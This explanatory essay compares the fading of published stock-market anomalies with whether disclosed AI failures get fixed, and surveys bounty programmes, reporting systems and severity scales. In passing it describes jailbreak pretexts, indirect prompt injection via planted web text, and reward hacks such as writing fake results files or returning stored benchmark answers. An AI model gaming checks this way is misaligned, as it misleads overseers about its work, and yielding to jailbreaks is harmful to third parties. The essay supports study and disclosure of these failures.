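# Do publicly disclosed AI failure modes get fixed the way published market anomalies vanish?

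## What is being compared, and what would count as fixed?

A market anomaly is a published pattern in which a known trait of a stock predicts later returns that standard theory does not explain. An AI failure mode is a repeatable way in which an AI system does something its developer did not intend. Researchers look for both and publish what they find, which informs people who have reasons to act on it. Economists have long tested whether published anomalies still hold in later data. The same question about AI failures is newer and harder to pose, partly because "fixed" can mean several things.

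### A market anomaly: small firms and large ones

Company size is the simplest example. Banz (1981), in *The Relationship Between Return and Market Value of Common Stocks*, found that small companies' shares on the New York Stock Exchange earned more on average than large companies' shares between 1936 and 1975, even after adjusting for risk. Under the capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of the time, a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the market, so size should have made no difference. Most of the effect came from the very smallest firms, and shares in average-sized firms earned about as much as shares in large ones.

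Researchers usually express an anomaly as a long-short return, the return from buying the stocks that the anomaly predicts will do better and selling short those it predicts will do worse. (A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and buys it back later, gaining if the price falls.) Banz's portfolios were long in small firms and short in large ones. Making these trades with real money helps close the gap in returns, because buying small firms' shares raises their price, and a higher price now means a lower return later. Trading that profits from a wrong price and corrects it in the process is called arbitrage.

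Banz could not tell whether size itself mattered or was a proxy for something else. The effect of publication should depend on the answer, as Wiggins (2016) explains in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, a digest of a study of 97 published patterns. The study splits each pattern's history into three periods: the years the original researchers studied, the gap between those years and publication, and the years after publication. A pattern that was only a fluke of searching through a lot of data should vanish in the second period, before anyone has read the paper. If the pattern came from mispricing, the return should shrink after publication as traders learn of the error, though costs and risks may stop them from removing all of it. If the extra return is payment for bearing a risk, it should continue, since knowing about the risk does not remove it.

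One anomaly's history is not enough to show which explanation is right. Small firms did worse than large ones in the United States and Britain for two decades after 1981, according to NBIM, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, but more recent evidence points to a reversal. The finance test therefore uses the average across many anomalies.

### Four kinds of AI failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a bookshop trains its website's assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer who words a request so that the assistant names the murderer has jailbroken it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and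 Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, treat this kind as the most worrying. In a June 2026 statement about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic similarly distinguished universal jailbreaks from narrower ones that extract some information in specific circumstances.

A prompt injection is an attack on the user of a model. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to research apartments. A landlord has planted text in one listing to make the assistant recommend that apartment, whatever the person asked for. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and also uses "prompt injection" for text that the user types, but only the indirect kind matters here.

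A reward hack is behaviour that scores well on the measure used to train or test a model without doing the intended task, and it needs no attacker. For example, a model that has to run a long calculation might write a plausible-looking results file without calculating anything, and an automatic checker that looks only at the file's format would pass it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a solution as a reward hack if it would break down on inputs the model has not seen or under a different testing set-up. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two causes, though it acknowledges that the boundary between them is fuzzy. Sometimes the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. In other cases the rule is reasonable, but the model has found a bug or an omission in its surroundings that lets it skip the work.

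A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models, and a benchmark weakness is a fault in that test. If the answers to a geography quiz are on the web, for example, a model trained on them can get full marks without knowing any geography. Researchers call this contamination. Another weakness is saturation, when leading models all score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them. A benchmark's checks can also fail to cover what the task asks for.

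Benchmark weaknesses and reward hacks often occur together. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes an audit that counts deliberate attempts to exploit the test. In one example, an AI agent returns stored public answers by part name instead of doing the work. The availability of those answers is a weakness of the test, and the agent's use of them is a reward hack, so a repair could change either the test or the agent.

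These failures can exist without hurting anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *flaw*, meaning conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of some policy, from an *incident*, a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A failure mode is a flaw in this sense, so a year without incidents is weak evidence that a developer has fixed it.

### Three outcomes, and three levels at which to look for them

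After a failure is disclosed, it can disappear, persist or be displaced. Displacement means that a different failure with the same effect replaces the one the developer patched. A patch here is any change meant to stop a known failure, whether a filter, a classifier (a separate program that screens inputs or outputs), further training or a new model. The three outcomes can be hard to tell apart because the verdict depends on how narrowly the observer defines the failure, as the bookshop example shows.

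A customer tells the assistant that she is the novel's proofreader and needs to check the last chapter. The assistant names the murderer, and she posts her exact sentence on a forum. Within a day, the shop adds a filter that blocks that sentence, so the failure disappears at the level of the *instance*, the one exact input. The next customer makes the same claim in different words and still gets the name. The failure therefore persists at the level of the *technique*, the family of similar inputs.

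The shop now trains the assistant on thousands of false claims of this sort, until it refuses even new ones and the technique no longer works. A month later, somebody discovers that the assistant will reveal the murderer in a puzzle for the shop's newsletter. This request involves no proofreader, but it spoils the novel just as much. Someone counting techniques would record displacement, because a new technique has replaced the old one. But the *cause*, the property of the system that makes the techniques work, hasn't changed. The assistant still has access to the whole plot, and it has learned to refuse only requests that resemble the ones in its training. To remove the cause, the shop would have to stop giving the assistant access to the endings.

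The same short history therefore supports saying that the shop fixed the failure in a day, that it took some weeks, or that it never did. When a technique stops working and another takes its place, the underlying cause very often remains.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define an attack instance as one particular alteration of a forbidden request and an attack method as a process for producing such alterations. These definitions closely match the first two levels. Confusing the two is a practical risk because developers could tune their systems to known attack prompts and test items without making the systems more robust in general. Partly for this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends keeping the exact prompts and items out of public view.

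OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble the manipulation of people, which makes filtering out malicious text much like detecting lies. It recommends limiting what an agent can do if someone fools it. For example, a confirmation step can stop an agent from sending private data to a stranger, but it doesn't stop the agent from obeying text it finds on a web page. Whether the step counts as a fix depends on which of these one describes as the failure.

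A fair comparison with finance matches market anomalies with techniques. An anomaly such as "small firms outperform large ones" describes hundreds of shares at once, so it is more like a technique than an instance. The closest financial counterpart of a single blocked sentence would be one share mispriced on one afternoon, and correcting that price would not show that an anomaly had disappeared.

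A failure can also stop mattering without anyone repairing it. In a draft jailbreak severity scale published in mid-2026, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability from December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then, when no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today it would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model behaves identically. In a question about what happens after disclosure, "disappears" therefore has to refer to the behaviour and not to the harm.

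### Who learns of the failure, and when

Disclosure means reporting a failure privately to the developer or making it public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both routes for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay researchers to report jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Many other jailbreakers post what they find on the social network X. Conventional software security has a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor first, waits through an embargo of a few months while the vendor works on a fix, and then publishes.

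There are also degrees of public disclosure. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, guidance from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, distinguishes limited disclosure, which holds back the technical details that attackers would want, from full disclosure, which typically includes a working demonstration. (The same guidance uses "private disclosure" for a vendor that warns only its own customers, a narrower meaning than the one here.)

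Finance has no real equivalent of private disclosure. An economist who finds an anomaly has no developer to notify, and any trader can read the journal article. But suppose an AI researcher reports a jailbreak privately in March, the developer patches it in April, and the researcher publishes in June. Anyone who measures from June will find the jailbreak already fixed and may conclude that disclosure did nothing. Failures reported under a permanent non-disclosure agreement, and their repairs, may never become public, so the publicly disclosed failures are not a random sample. Disclosure dates can be hard to pin down in finance too. Wiggins points out that two economists described the elements of trend-following in 1937, seventy-five years before a well-known paper on the subject.

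### Attack success rate, and who keeps the score

Researchers usually measure jailbreaks and prompt injections by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. To decide which attempts succeeded, they use a "judge", which may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another AI model.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight known attacks on three small models, with 50 harmful requests per model. One judge counted any response as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases, and it scored an attack based on translation as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A second judge, a language model, scored responses on whether they refused and how specific and convincing they were. It counted 4 successes in 150 (2.7%). The researchers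 read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. The language model was not always the strictest judge. On a different attack, it counted 56 successes where a third judge counted none.

The number of tries matters as well, because a single refusal is weak evidence that a failure is gone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in ninety attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent one older model, Llama 2, the same 50 requests 100 times each without any jailbreak. For half of the requests, at least one of the hundred answers passed the language-model judge.

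Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of attack success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. To show that a patch cut a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 5%, researchers must use the same judge, the same requests and the same number of tries before and after the patch. Attack success rates have no common unit like the percent per month used for long-short returns.

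An AI version of the finance test would measure each of a large set of disclosed techniques three times under fixed conditions: in the original experiment, again before disclosure, and again afterwards. As in finance, the second measurement would help separate luck in the original result from the effect of disclosure. A researcher who tries many prompts and reports the best one has probably been a little lucky, so that prompt's success rate may drop on a second run even without a patch.

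Nobody appears to have run such a test. The closest study is *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which used upvotes and downvotes on a jailbreak-sharing site to track jailbreaks' popularity during 2023. A jailbreak's popularity can fall because it has stopped working or because people have become interested in a newer one, so popularity doesn't measure success. For now, any comparison between AI failures and market anomalies is an analogy between datasets that different people collected for different purposes.

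## What happens to market anomalies after they are published?

In the study that Wiggins summarised, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 published anomalies. They found that the average anomaly's long-short return was 58% lower after publication than in the data used by the paper that first reported it. This fall is called post-publication decay. Other researchers have since found similar falls in American data, though they disagree about the cause. A large study of 38 other countries found no reliable fall.

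### Ninety-seven anomalies in three windows

McLean and Pontiff took their 97 stock characteristics from 80 studies in peer-reviewed finance, accounting and economics journals. Each study had reported a statistically significant link between a characteristic and later returns. For most characteristics, McLean and Pontiff sorted stocks each month, bought the fifth that the original study favoured and sold short the fifth it disfavoured. They didn't copy every study exactly, partly because papers often leave out details of their calculations. In their version, 12 of the 97 anomalies were weak even in the period the original study covered, but excluding them barely changed the results.

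Two dates separate the three windows: the last month of the original study's data and the month on the cover of the journal. To measure how returns changed between windows, McLean and Pontiff fitted one equation to all the monthly returns up to 2013:

R(i,t) = α(i) + β₁ × PostSample(i,t) + β₂ × PostPublication(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here R(i,t) is the long-short return on anomaly i in month t, α(i) is that anomaly's own starting level, and e(i,t) is noise. PostSample equals 1 in the months between the end of the original data and publication, and 0 otherwise. PostPublication equals 1 after publication, and 0 before. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ therefore both measure changes from an anomaly's own returns in the original sample. An anomaly that earned 1.00% a month in the original sample, 0.80% in the gap before publication and 0.40% afterwards would have β₁ = −0.20 and β₂ = −0.60.

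The actual estimates were β₁ = −0.150 and β₂ = −0.337 percentage points a month. The average return in the original samples was 0.582% a month, so the declines are 0.150 / 0.582, or 26%, before publication and 0.337 / 0.582, or 58%, after it. Simple averages for the three windows give slightly different percentages:

| Window | Average length | Average monthly return | Fall, from simple averages | Fall, from the regression |
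|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 31% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 55% | 58% |

The simple averages count every anomaly equally. The regression pools individual months, so anomalies with longer records after publication have more influence on the result.

The estimates match none of three possible explanations. If every anomaly were a fluke, both coefficients would be close to −0.582. If the patterns were real and traders ignored the research, both would be close to zero. If the patterns were pricing errors and readers of the journals corrected them completely, β₁ would be near zero and β₂ near −0.582. McLean and Pontiff could reject both the hypothesis that returns stay the same after publication and the hypothesis that they disappear. They could also reject the hypothesis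 that the two coefficients are equal, so returns fell further after publication.

The percentages are imprecise. The range within two standard errors is about 0% to 52% for the first decline and 27% to 89% for the second.

### How much of the fall is luck?

The 26% decline before publication mixes two effects. The first is statistical bias, the part of a published return that was luck. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, give an extreme example. They built 3,160 long-short portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying every company whose symbol begins with one letter and shorting those whose symbols begin with another. The portfolios whose past returns passed an ordinary test of statistical significance went on to earn about zero on average.

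The second effect is early trading. Drafts of the papers appeared on SSRN, a website for working papers, about a year before journal publication on average. Traders who read a draft could start correcting prices then, so the 26% includes any effect of their trades. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper bound on statistical bias. They attribute the remaining 32 points (58 − 26) to traders who learned from publication, and treat that figure as a lower bound.

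The upper bound depends on early trading lowering returns. But when money first flows into the stocks that a strategy based on an anomaly would buy, it raises their prices, which can make the anomaly look better for a while. An inflow before publication would therefore hide some of the bias. McLean and Pontiff considered whether new money might similarly delay the decline after publication for anomalies whose portfolios change slowly. They found some sign of a delay, but it wasn't statistically significant.

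The timing suggests that luck explains a fairly small part of the decline. Any returns due to luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, yet McLean and Pontiff found almost no fall in the first 12 months after that point. From then until two years after publication, returns were more than 0.20 percentage points a month below their original level. The shortfall grew to about 0.41 points in the third year and 0.43 in the fourth, shrank to 0.21 in the fifth and averaged 0.34 after that. Each period covers so few months that the ups and downs may be noise.

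*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research (2022)* makes the same argument from a larger collection of anomalies. Their average returns were about 25% lower three years after the original samples ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. The bias accounts for only about 12 points of that 50% decline, according to a separate statistical estimate. The other 38 points would then be a real fall in the return investors could expect, whatever the cause.

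### Signs of traders at work

McLean and Pontiff also looked for evidence that traders had acted on the research. One measure was short interest, the share of a company's stock that short sellers have borrowed and sold. In the original samples, short interest was 0.143 percentage points higher among the stocks an anomaly disfavoured than among those it favoured. The difference was 0.166 points larger between the end of the samples and publication, and 0.315 points larger after publication, when it was roughly three times its original size. The number of shares traded in these stocks also rose by 18.7% after publication, even after McLean and Pontiff accounted for the general growth of trading.

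Before publication, an anomaly's return tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished anomalies. After publication, that link nearly disappeared, and its return moved with those of other published anomalies instead. One explanation is that the same funds were trading many published anomalies, so money flowing into or out of those funds affected all of those anomalies' returns.

If traders are correcting prices, more of an anomaly should survive where trading is expensive or risky. Economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage. McLean and Pontiff used five measures of them, including company size, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the part of a stock's volatility that traders can't easily hedge, and combined the five into an index. After publication, anomalies had lower returns in stocks that were cheap to trade on all five measures and the index, and five of the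 six results were statistically significant. This is consistent with traders correcting prices more where arbitrage is cheap. However, most of the measures showed a similar difference before publication, so the result is better evidence of where returns survive than of how much publication reduced them.

Investors may also discover an anomaly without academic help. Chicago Booth's *Market-Beating Stock Strategies Don't Last* describes a 2024 working paper in which Benjamin Marrow and Stefan Nagel asked what an investor could have learned at each point in the past century. Their model predicted next month's returns from the previous ten years of monthly returns, using only data available at the time. It picked up three famous anomalies long before the best-known papers on them:

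- *Long-term reversal*, in which past losers over several years go on to beat past winners, was visible by the early 1970s. The influential paper came out in 1985.
- *Momentum*, in which stocks that have risen over the past year or so keep doing better than those that have fallen, was visible as early as the 1960s. The paper came out in 1993.
- *Short-term reversal*, in which one month's winners and losers tend to swap places the next month, was visible as early as the 1950s. The paper came out in 1990.

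Marrow and Nagel conclude that these anomalies weakened as investors learned of them, and weakened further after publication. But long-term reversal sometimes regained strength, and McLean and Pontiff cite a 2001 paper by momentum's discoverers that found higher momentum returns after their 1993 study. By 2008, according to Marrow and Nagel, momentum had largely faded. A test of momentum alone could therefore show returns either rising or falling after publication, depending on when its data ended.

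An anomaly can also look weaker than it is when the market reacts faster to information. Researchers usually measure monthly returns and allow several months for companies' accounts to become public. *Anomaly Time* (Bowles, Reed and colleagues, 2019) instead used the exact dates on which accounting information came out. It found that all of the anomaly return came within 120 days of the announcement, and in recent years most of it came in the first five days. Investors who wait for months may find nothing, even if they could still have profited by trading at once.

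### The decline is mostly American

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, ran the three-window test on 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets, with data from 1980 to 2015. Their American results closely match McLean and Pontiff's. Returns in the United States averaged 72.4 basis points (0.724%) a month in the original samples. They were 38% lower between the end of those samples and publication, and 62% lower after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable fall after publication. Depending on how the countries were grouped and the stocks weighted, the average change abroad ranged from a 19% fall to a 42% rise.

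The anomalies did exist abroad. With each stock weighted equally, the average anomaly earned between 42 and 56 basis points a month after publication in the international samples, compared with 29 in the United States. In the original sample periods, the American average had been higher.

This is evidence against luck as the main explanation. A pattern that appeared in American data by chance would be unlikely to appear in Germany or Canada too, especially in later years. Anomalies in the major foreign markets, measured after the original American samples had ended, were about two-thirds as large as the original American results. Jacobs and Müller infer that most anomalies are real pricing errors. They think arbitrage also explains much of the fall before publication. McLean and Pontiff say bias could account for up to 26 points of that fall.

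If so, we need to explain why traders corrected American prices but not foreign ones. Company size accounts for some of the difference, since large companies' shares are cheaper to trade. Jacobs and Müller compared anomalies that had paid similarly high returns in the United States and abroad, using only companies larger than the New York Stock Exchange median. With each stock counted equally, the decline was then 76% to 82% in the United States and 25% to 38% abroad, though most of these foreign estimates were too noisy to be statistically reliable. Jacobs and Müller attribute the remaining difference to barriers that keep investment money from moving freely between countries. Another reason may be that most of the original papers studied American stocks, so investors elsewhere had to guess that the same patterns would hold.

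Returns from before the original samples suggest a larger role for luck. Nobody could have traded on a study before its data began, so lower returns in that period can't be an effect of publication. Linnainmaa and Roberts, whose work Jacobs and Müller discuss, studied 36 accounting anomalies and found that returns adjusted for market risk were about 60% lower both before and after the original samples than during them. *What Drives Anomaly Decay?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a larger set of anomalies and found returns 33% lower before the samples and 22% lower after them. Markets several decades apart differ in other ways, so these gaps may not be entirely due to luck, but they are hard to reconcile with a bias of only 12%.

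### Publication or cheaper trading

Many anomalies became public around the time trading became much cheaper. In 2001, American exchanges finished switching from prices in sixteenths of a dollar to prices in cents, known as decimalisation, which cut the smallest possible step between two prices from 6.25 cents to one cent. Electronic and algorithmic trading spread over the same period.

Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014), in *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity*, found that the average return on a strategy built from prominent anomalies roughly halved after decimalisation. They link the decline to growth in hedge fund assets, short selling and share turnover. Their explanation is still arbitrage, but they argue that it became easier for every anomaly at once, regardless of how recently each had been published.

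Brogaard and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the decline in anomaly returns. The average return of the 204 anomalies they studied fell by 1.3 percentage points, from a peak of about 1.6% a month around 2000 to 0.3% two decades later. Their regression associated 0.80 points of that drop (61%) with decimalisation and 0.14 points (11%) with publication. They attributed the remaining 28% to general changes in the market. LeCompte reports in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* that an August 2024 draft of the paper kept the 61% figure.

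This division is fragile for two reasons. First, it starts from a single peak, reached as the technology-stock bubble burst, and a different starting year would change every share. Second, the regression gives each calendar year its own baseline. Because decimalisation affected all the anomalies at the same time, its effect can then be estimated only within 2001, when some months came before the change and others after. The estimate of 0.80 points therefore depends on comparing the first few months of an unusual year with the rest of it.

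McLean and Pontiff dealt with the same problem by giving every month its own baseline, so that the regression compares published anomalies with unpublished ones in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that weakens all anomalies equally. The decline after publication was still 31.0 basis points a month, or 53% of the original average. This is the best evidence that publication has an effect of its own, but it doesn't rule out that cheaper trading weakened the kinds of anomaly already published more than other kinds.

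The two explanations also depend on each other. To exploit an anomaly, traders need to know about it, and it has to earn more than it costs to trade. If traders learn about a pricing error from a published paper and decimalisation later makes it profitable to correct, both were necessary, so the correction can't be split into a percentage due to each.

### Patterns that nobody had published

A direct way to isolate the effect of publication would be to compare published anomalies with similar unpublished patterns. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann came close to this. They calculated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory about which should matter. For each published anomaly, they kept every ratio whose average long-short return over the anomaly's original study period was more than two standard errors from zero. This left an average of about 6,000 ratios per anomaly. They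 then compared the returns of the anomalies and the ratios after that period.

The published anomalies kept 53% of their original return on average, and the ratios kept 51%. On a simple reading, this small difference suggests that publication causes little of the decline.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because the ratios weren't independent of the published research. Using only data from 1963 to 1980, Chen and colleagues found that the strongest ratios concerned subjects such as company investment, share issues and inventories, on which economists published well-known papers years later. Investors trading on a published anomaly about inventories would also have eroded the returns on dozens of similar unpublished ratios.

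The strongest ratios from 1963–1980 kept their full returns on average between 1981 and 2004, but earned only about 40% of the original level after 2004. This timing looks more like a change in the market than the gradual disappearance of luck, although many of the papers on these subjects also came out between 1996 and 2008. In Chen and colleagues' regression on the published anomalies, a term for the years after 2004 accounted for a drop of about 60% of the original return. With that term included, anomalies without a risk-based explanation showed almost no separate decline after their original samples ended. The regression had no term for publication, so it doesn't directly contradict McLean and Pontiff's month-by-month comparison.

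The same study casts doubt on whether payments for risk survive publication. Chen and colleagues classed 36 of 199 anomalies as compensation for risk, based on the explanations in the original papers. Returns on these anomalies fell by 71% after the original samples, compared with 42% for the rest, even though risk-based returns should have lasted best. Because so few anomalies were risk-based, the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant, but the fall in risk-based returns is clear. Either these anomalies were pricing errors rather than compensation for risk, or the risks weren't stable.

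### What an investor could still earn

All the returns so far leave out trading costs. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimated these costs from the gap between buying and selling prices. In the original samples, their average anomaly earned 68 basis points a month before costs and 44 after. Following publication, it earned 9 basis points a month net of costs, and only 4 in data from after 2005. These figures exclude the cost of borrowing shares to sell short, which Chen and Velikov put at roughly 10 to 20 basis points a month, so the true average return after publication was probably below zero.

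Decay is partial partly because traders who correct prices for profit have no reason to continue once the next trade costs more than it earns. An anomaly can therefore remain in the price data long after it has stopped being worth exploiting, so McLean and Pontiff's surviving return is consistent with Chen and Velikov's near-zero profit. A developer that patches its own AI system doesn't face this limit from trading costs.

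Company size matters here too. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, calculated the median monthly return, before costs, of about 200 anomalies:

| Period | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 basis points | 26 basis points |
| After 2005 | 19 basis points | 7 basis points |

A few anomalies still did well after 2005 among the larger stocks (those making up the top 90% of the market's value, up to 3,000 companies), and the best earned 66 basis points a month. But among 200 worthless strategies, some would do well by chance. Chen and Welch compared the spread of the results with the spread that chance alone would produce, and found that only about 8% of the variation reflected real differences between anomalies. Adjusting for this shrank the best anomaly's return to about 6 basis points a month.

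For larger American stocks, then, the evidence no longer rules out that the anomalies have disappeared completely. McLean and Pontiff could reject that possibility because they used all stocks, including very small ones, and because much of their data came from before 2006. Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real and that investors have largely traded them away. But their table divides the data by calendar date rather than by when each anomaly was published, so it can't separate the effect of research from that of cheaper trading. Their study also isn't independent confirmation of the earlier results, because Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board co-wrote all three studies on mined ratios, trading costs and large stocks. All three use the same open collection of anomalies, as do Brogaard and colleagues.

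### An agreed decline and a disputed cause

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, examined which anomalies decay most. Across 72 anomalies, the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) was 43% lower after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in decay, with more recently published anomalies losing more. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depended on a few stocks, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit an anomaly explained almost no further variation.

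This is weaker evidence for luck over arbitrage than it first appears, because the most useful predictor, the publication date, fits both explanations. Later researchers may have had to search harder for new patterns and so found more flukes, while later traders could read and act on a paper faster. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting (2025)* adds that changes in the reward for bearing risk, in volatility, in trading costs or in the set of stocks studied can all produce a similar decline. A fall in returns therefore doesn't by itself show that investors have crowded into a strategy.

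Estimates of publication's role therefore differ widely. By McLean and Pontiff's figures, publication accounts for at least 32 of the 58 percentage points of decline, or 55%. Brogaard and colleagues attribute 11% of the decline to it, but they measured from a different starting point. Studies agree much more about the size of the decline. In American data, the average anomaly has lost roughly half its return since the original study. The median anomaly return in larger American stocks was about three-quarters lower after 2005 than before. In most other countries, there is no reliable decline after publication.

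## Who removes the flaw, and what do they gain by it?

Suppose a share is worth $10 but trades at $9. A trader who spots the error buys some, hoping to sell at $10. Her order uses up the offers at $9, so the next buyer has to pay $9.10 and the one after that $9.20. If trading costs 20 cents a share, buying stops being worthwhile at about $9.80, and by then most of the error has gone. Nobody had to report the error or get an authority to confirm it. The trader helped correct the price by trying to make money, though she may not care whether prices are accurate.

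Exploiting an AI failure does not fix it. After a customer tricks the bookshop's assistant into naming the murderer, the assistant is just as easy to trick, and other customers can do the same. Only a change to the system will stop them, and usually only the developer can make that change. A business that builds on another company's model can add its own filter, but it usually can't repair the model.

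A hedge fund helps remove an anomaly even if it hides its strategy, because its trades move prices and leave less profit for everyone else. A jailbreaker who keeps quiet leaves the failure open, and has a reason to, because a patch would make the jailbreak worthless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market.

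Exploiting a flaw can lead to its repair if the developer monitors the system. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks, a policy that has reduced customers' goodwill. The more people use a jailbreak on a monitored system, the more likely the developer is to notice. But the developer still has to recognise the attack, decide that it matters and pay for the repair.

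### Getting a report to the developer

If the developer doesn't notice a failure, someone else has to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the vulnerability policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reports of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI failures explicitly. Of the 11 companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, 3 accepted reports of them, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injections and 9 of 10 for model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by studying its answers.

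These numbers are small, but they fit a simple explanation based on who gets hurt. Model extraction takes a company's intellectual property, and prompt injection harms its customers. A jailbreak gives users something they asked for, and any victims are usually strangers to both the user and the company. According to Piao and colleagues, one reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Other companies wrote that AI failures were hard to reproduce, had no measurable effect on security or couldn't be fixed directly.

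Researchers can earn money by reporting other AI failures. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* puts the company's rewards for AI-related reports at more than $430,000. However, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google's dedicated AI bounty programme excluded jailbreaks at launch, though the company still encouraged researchers to report them by other means.

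Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the routes open to an outsider who had found a jailbreak by August 2026:

| Developer | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same subjects | The same, and the agreement covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
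| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid, open to anyone, and allows publication once the timing is agreed |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A general safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None specified | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme |

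In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the SpaceXAI address to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and both writers have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer has ignored a report or patched the failure without replying.

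When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, the non-disclosure agreements cause a further problem because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, they don't clearly allow a researcher who has told one developer to warn the others. A trader who corrects a share's price corrects it for everybody, but each AI developer has to learn of a shared jailbreak and patch it separately. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have an information-sharing agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

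Longpre's group built FLARE-AI to deal with this. A researcher fills in one form, and the system produces a standard report that it can send to several developers, incident databases and security agencies. One recipient is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff review the report and can arrange disclosure with every affected company. It is too early to judge the results. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. FLARE-AI also can't make a developer act on the reports.

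### Deciding whether a failure is worth fixing

A trader can tell how serious a pricing error is from the profit she can make on it, but a developer has to judge how serious a reported failure is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports of their own failures, often by unpublished rules, and that a company that advertises its resistance to attack has a reason to rate those failures as less serious.

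The draft scale that Anthropic has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, is an attempt at a shared standard. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and it scores them on four questions:

- *Capability gain*: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
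- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill does an attacker need to turn the technique into a working attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders can raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

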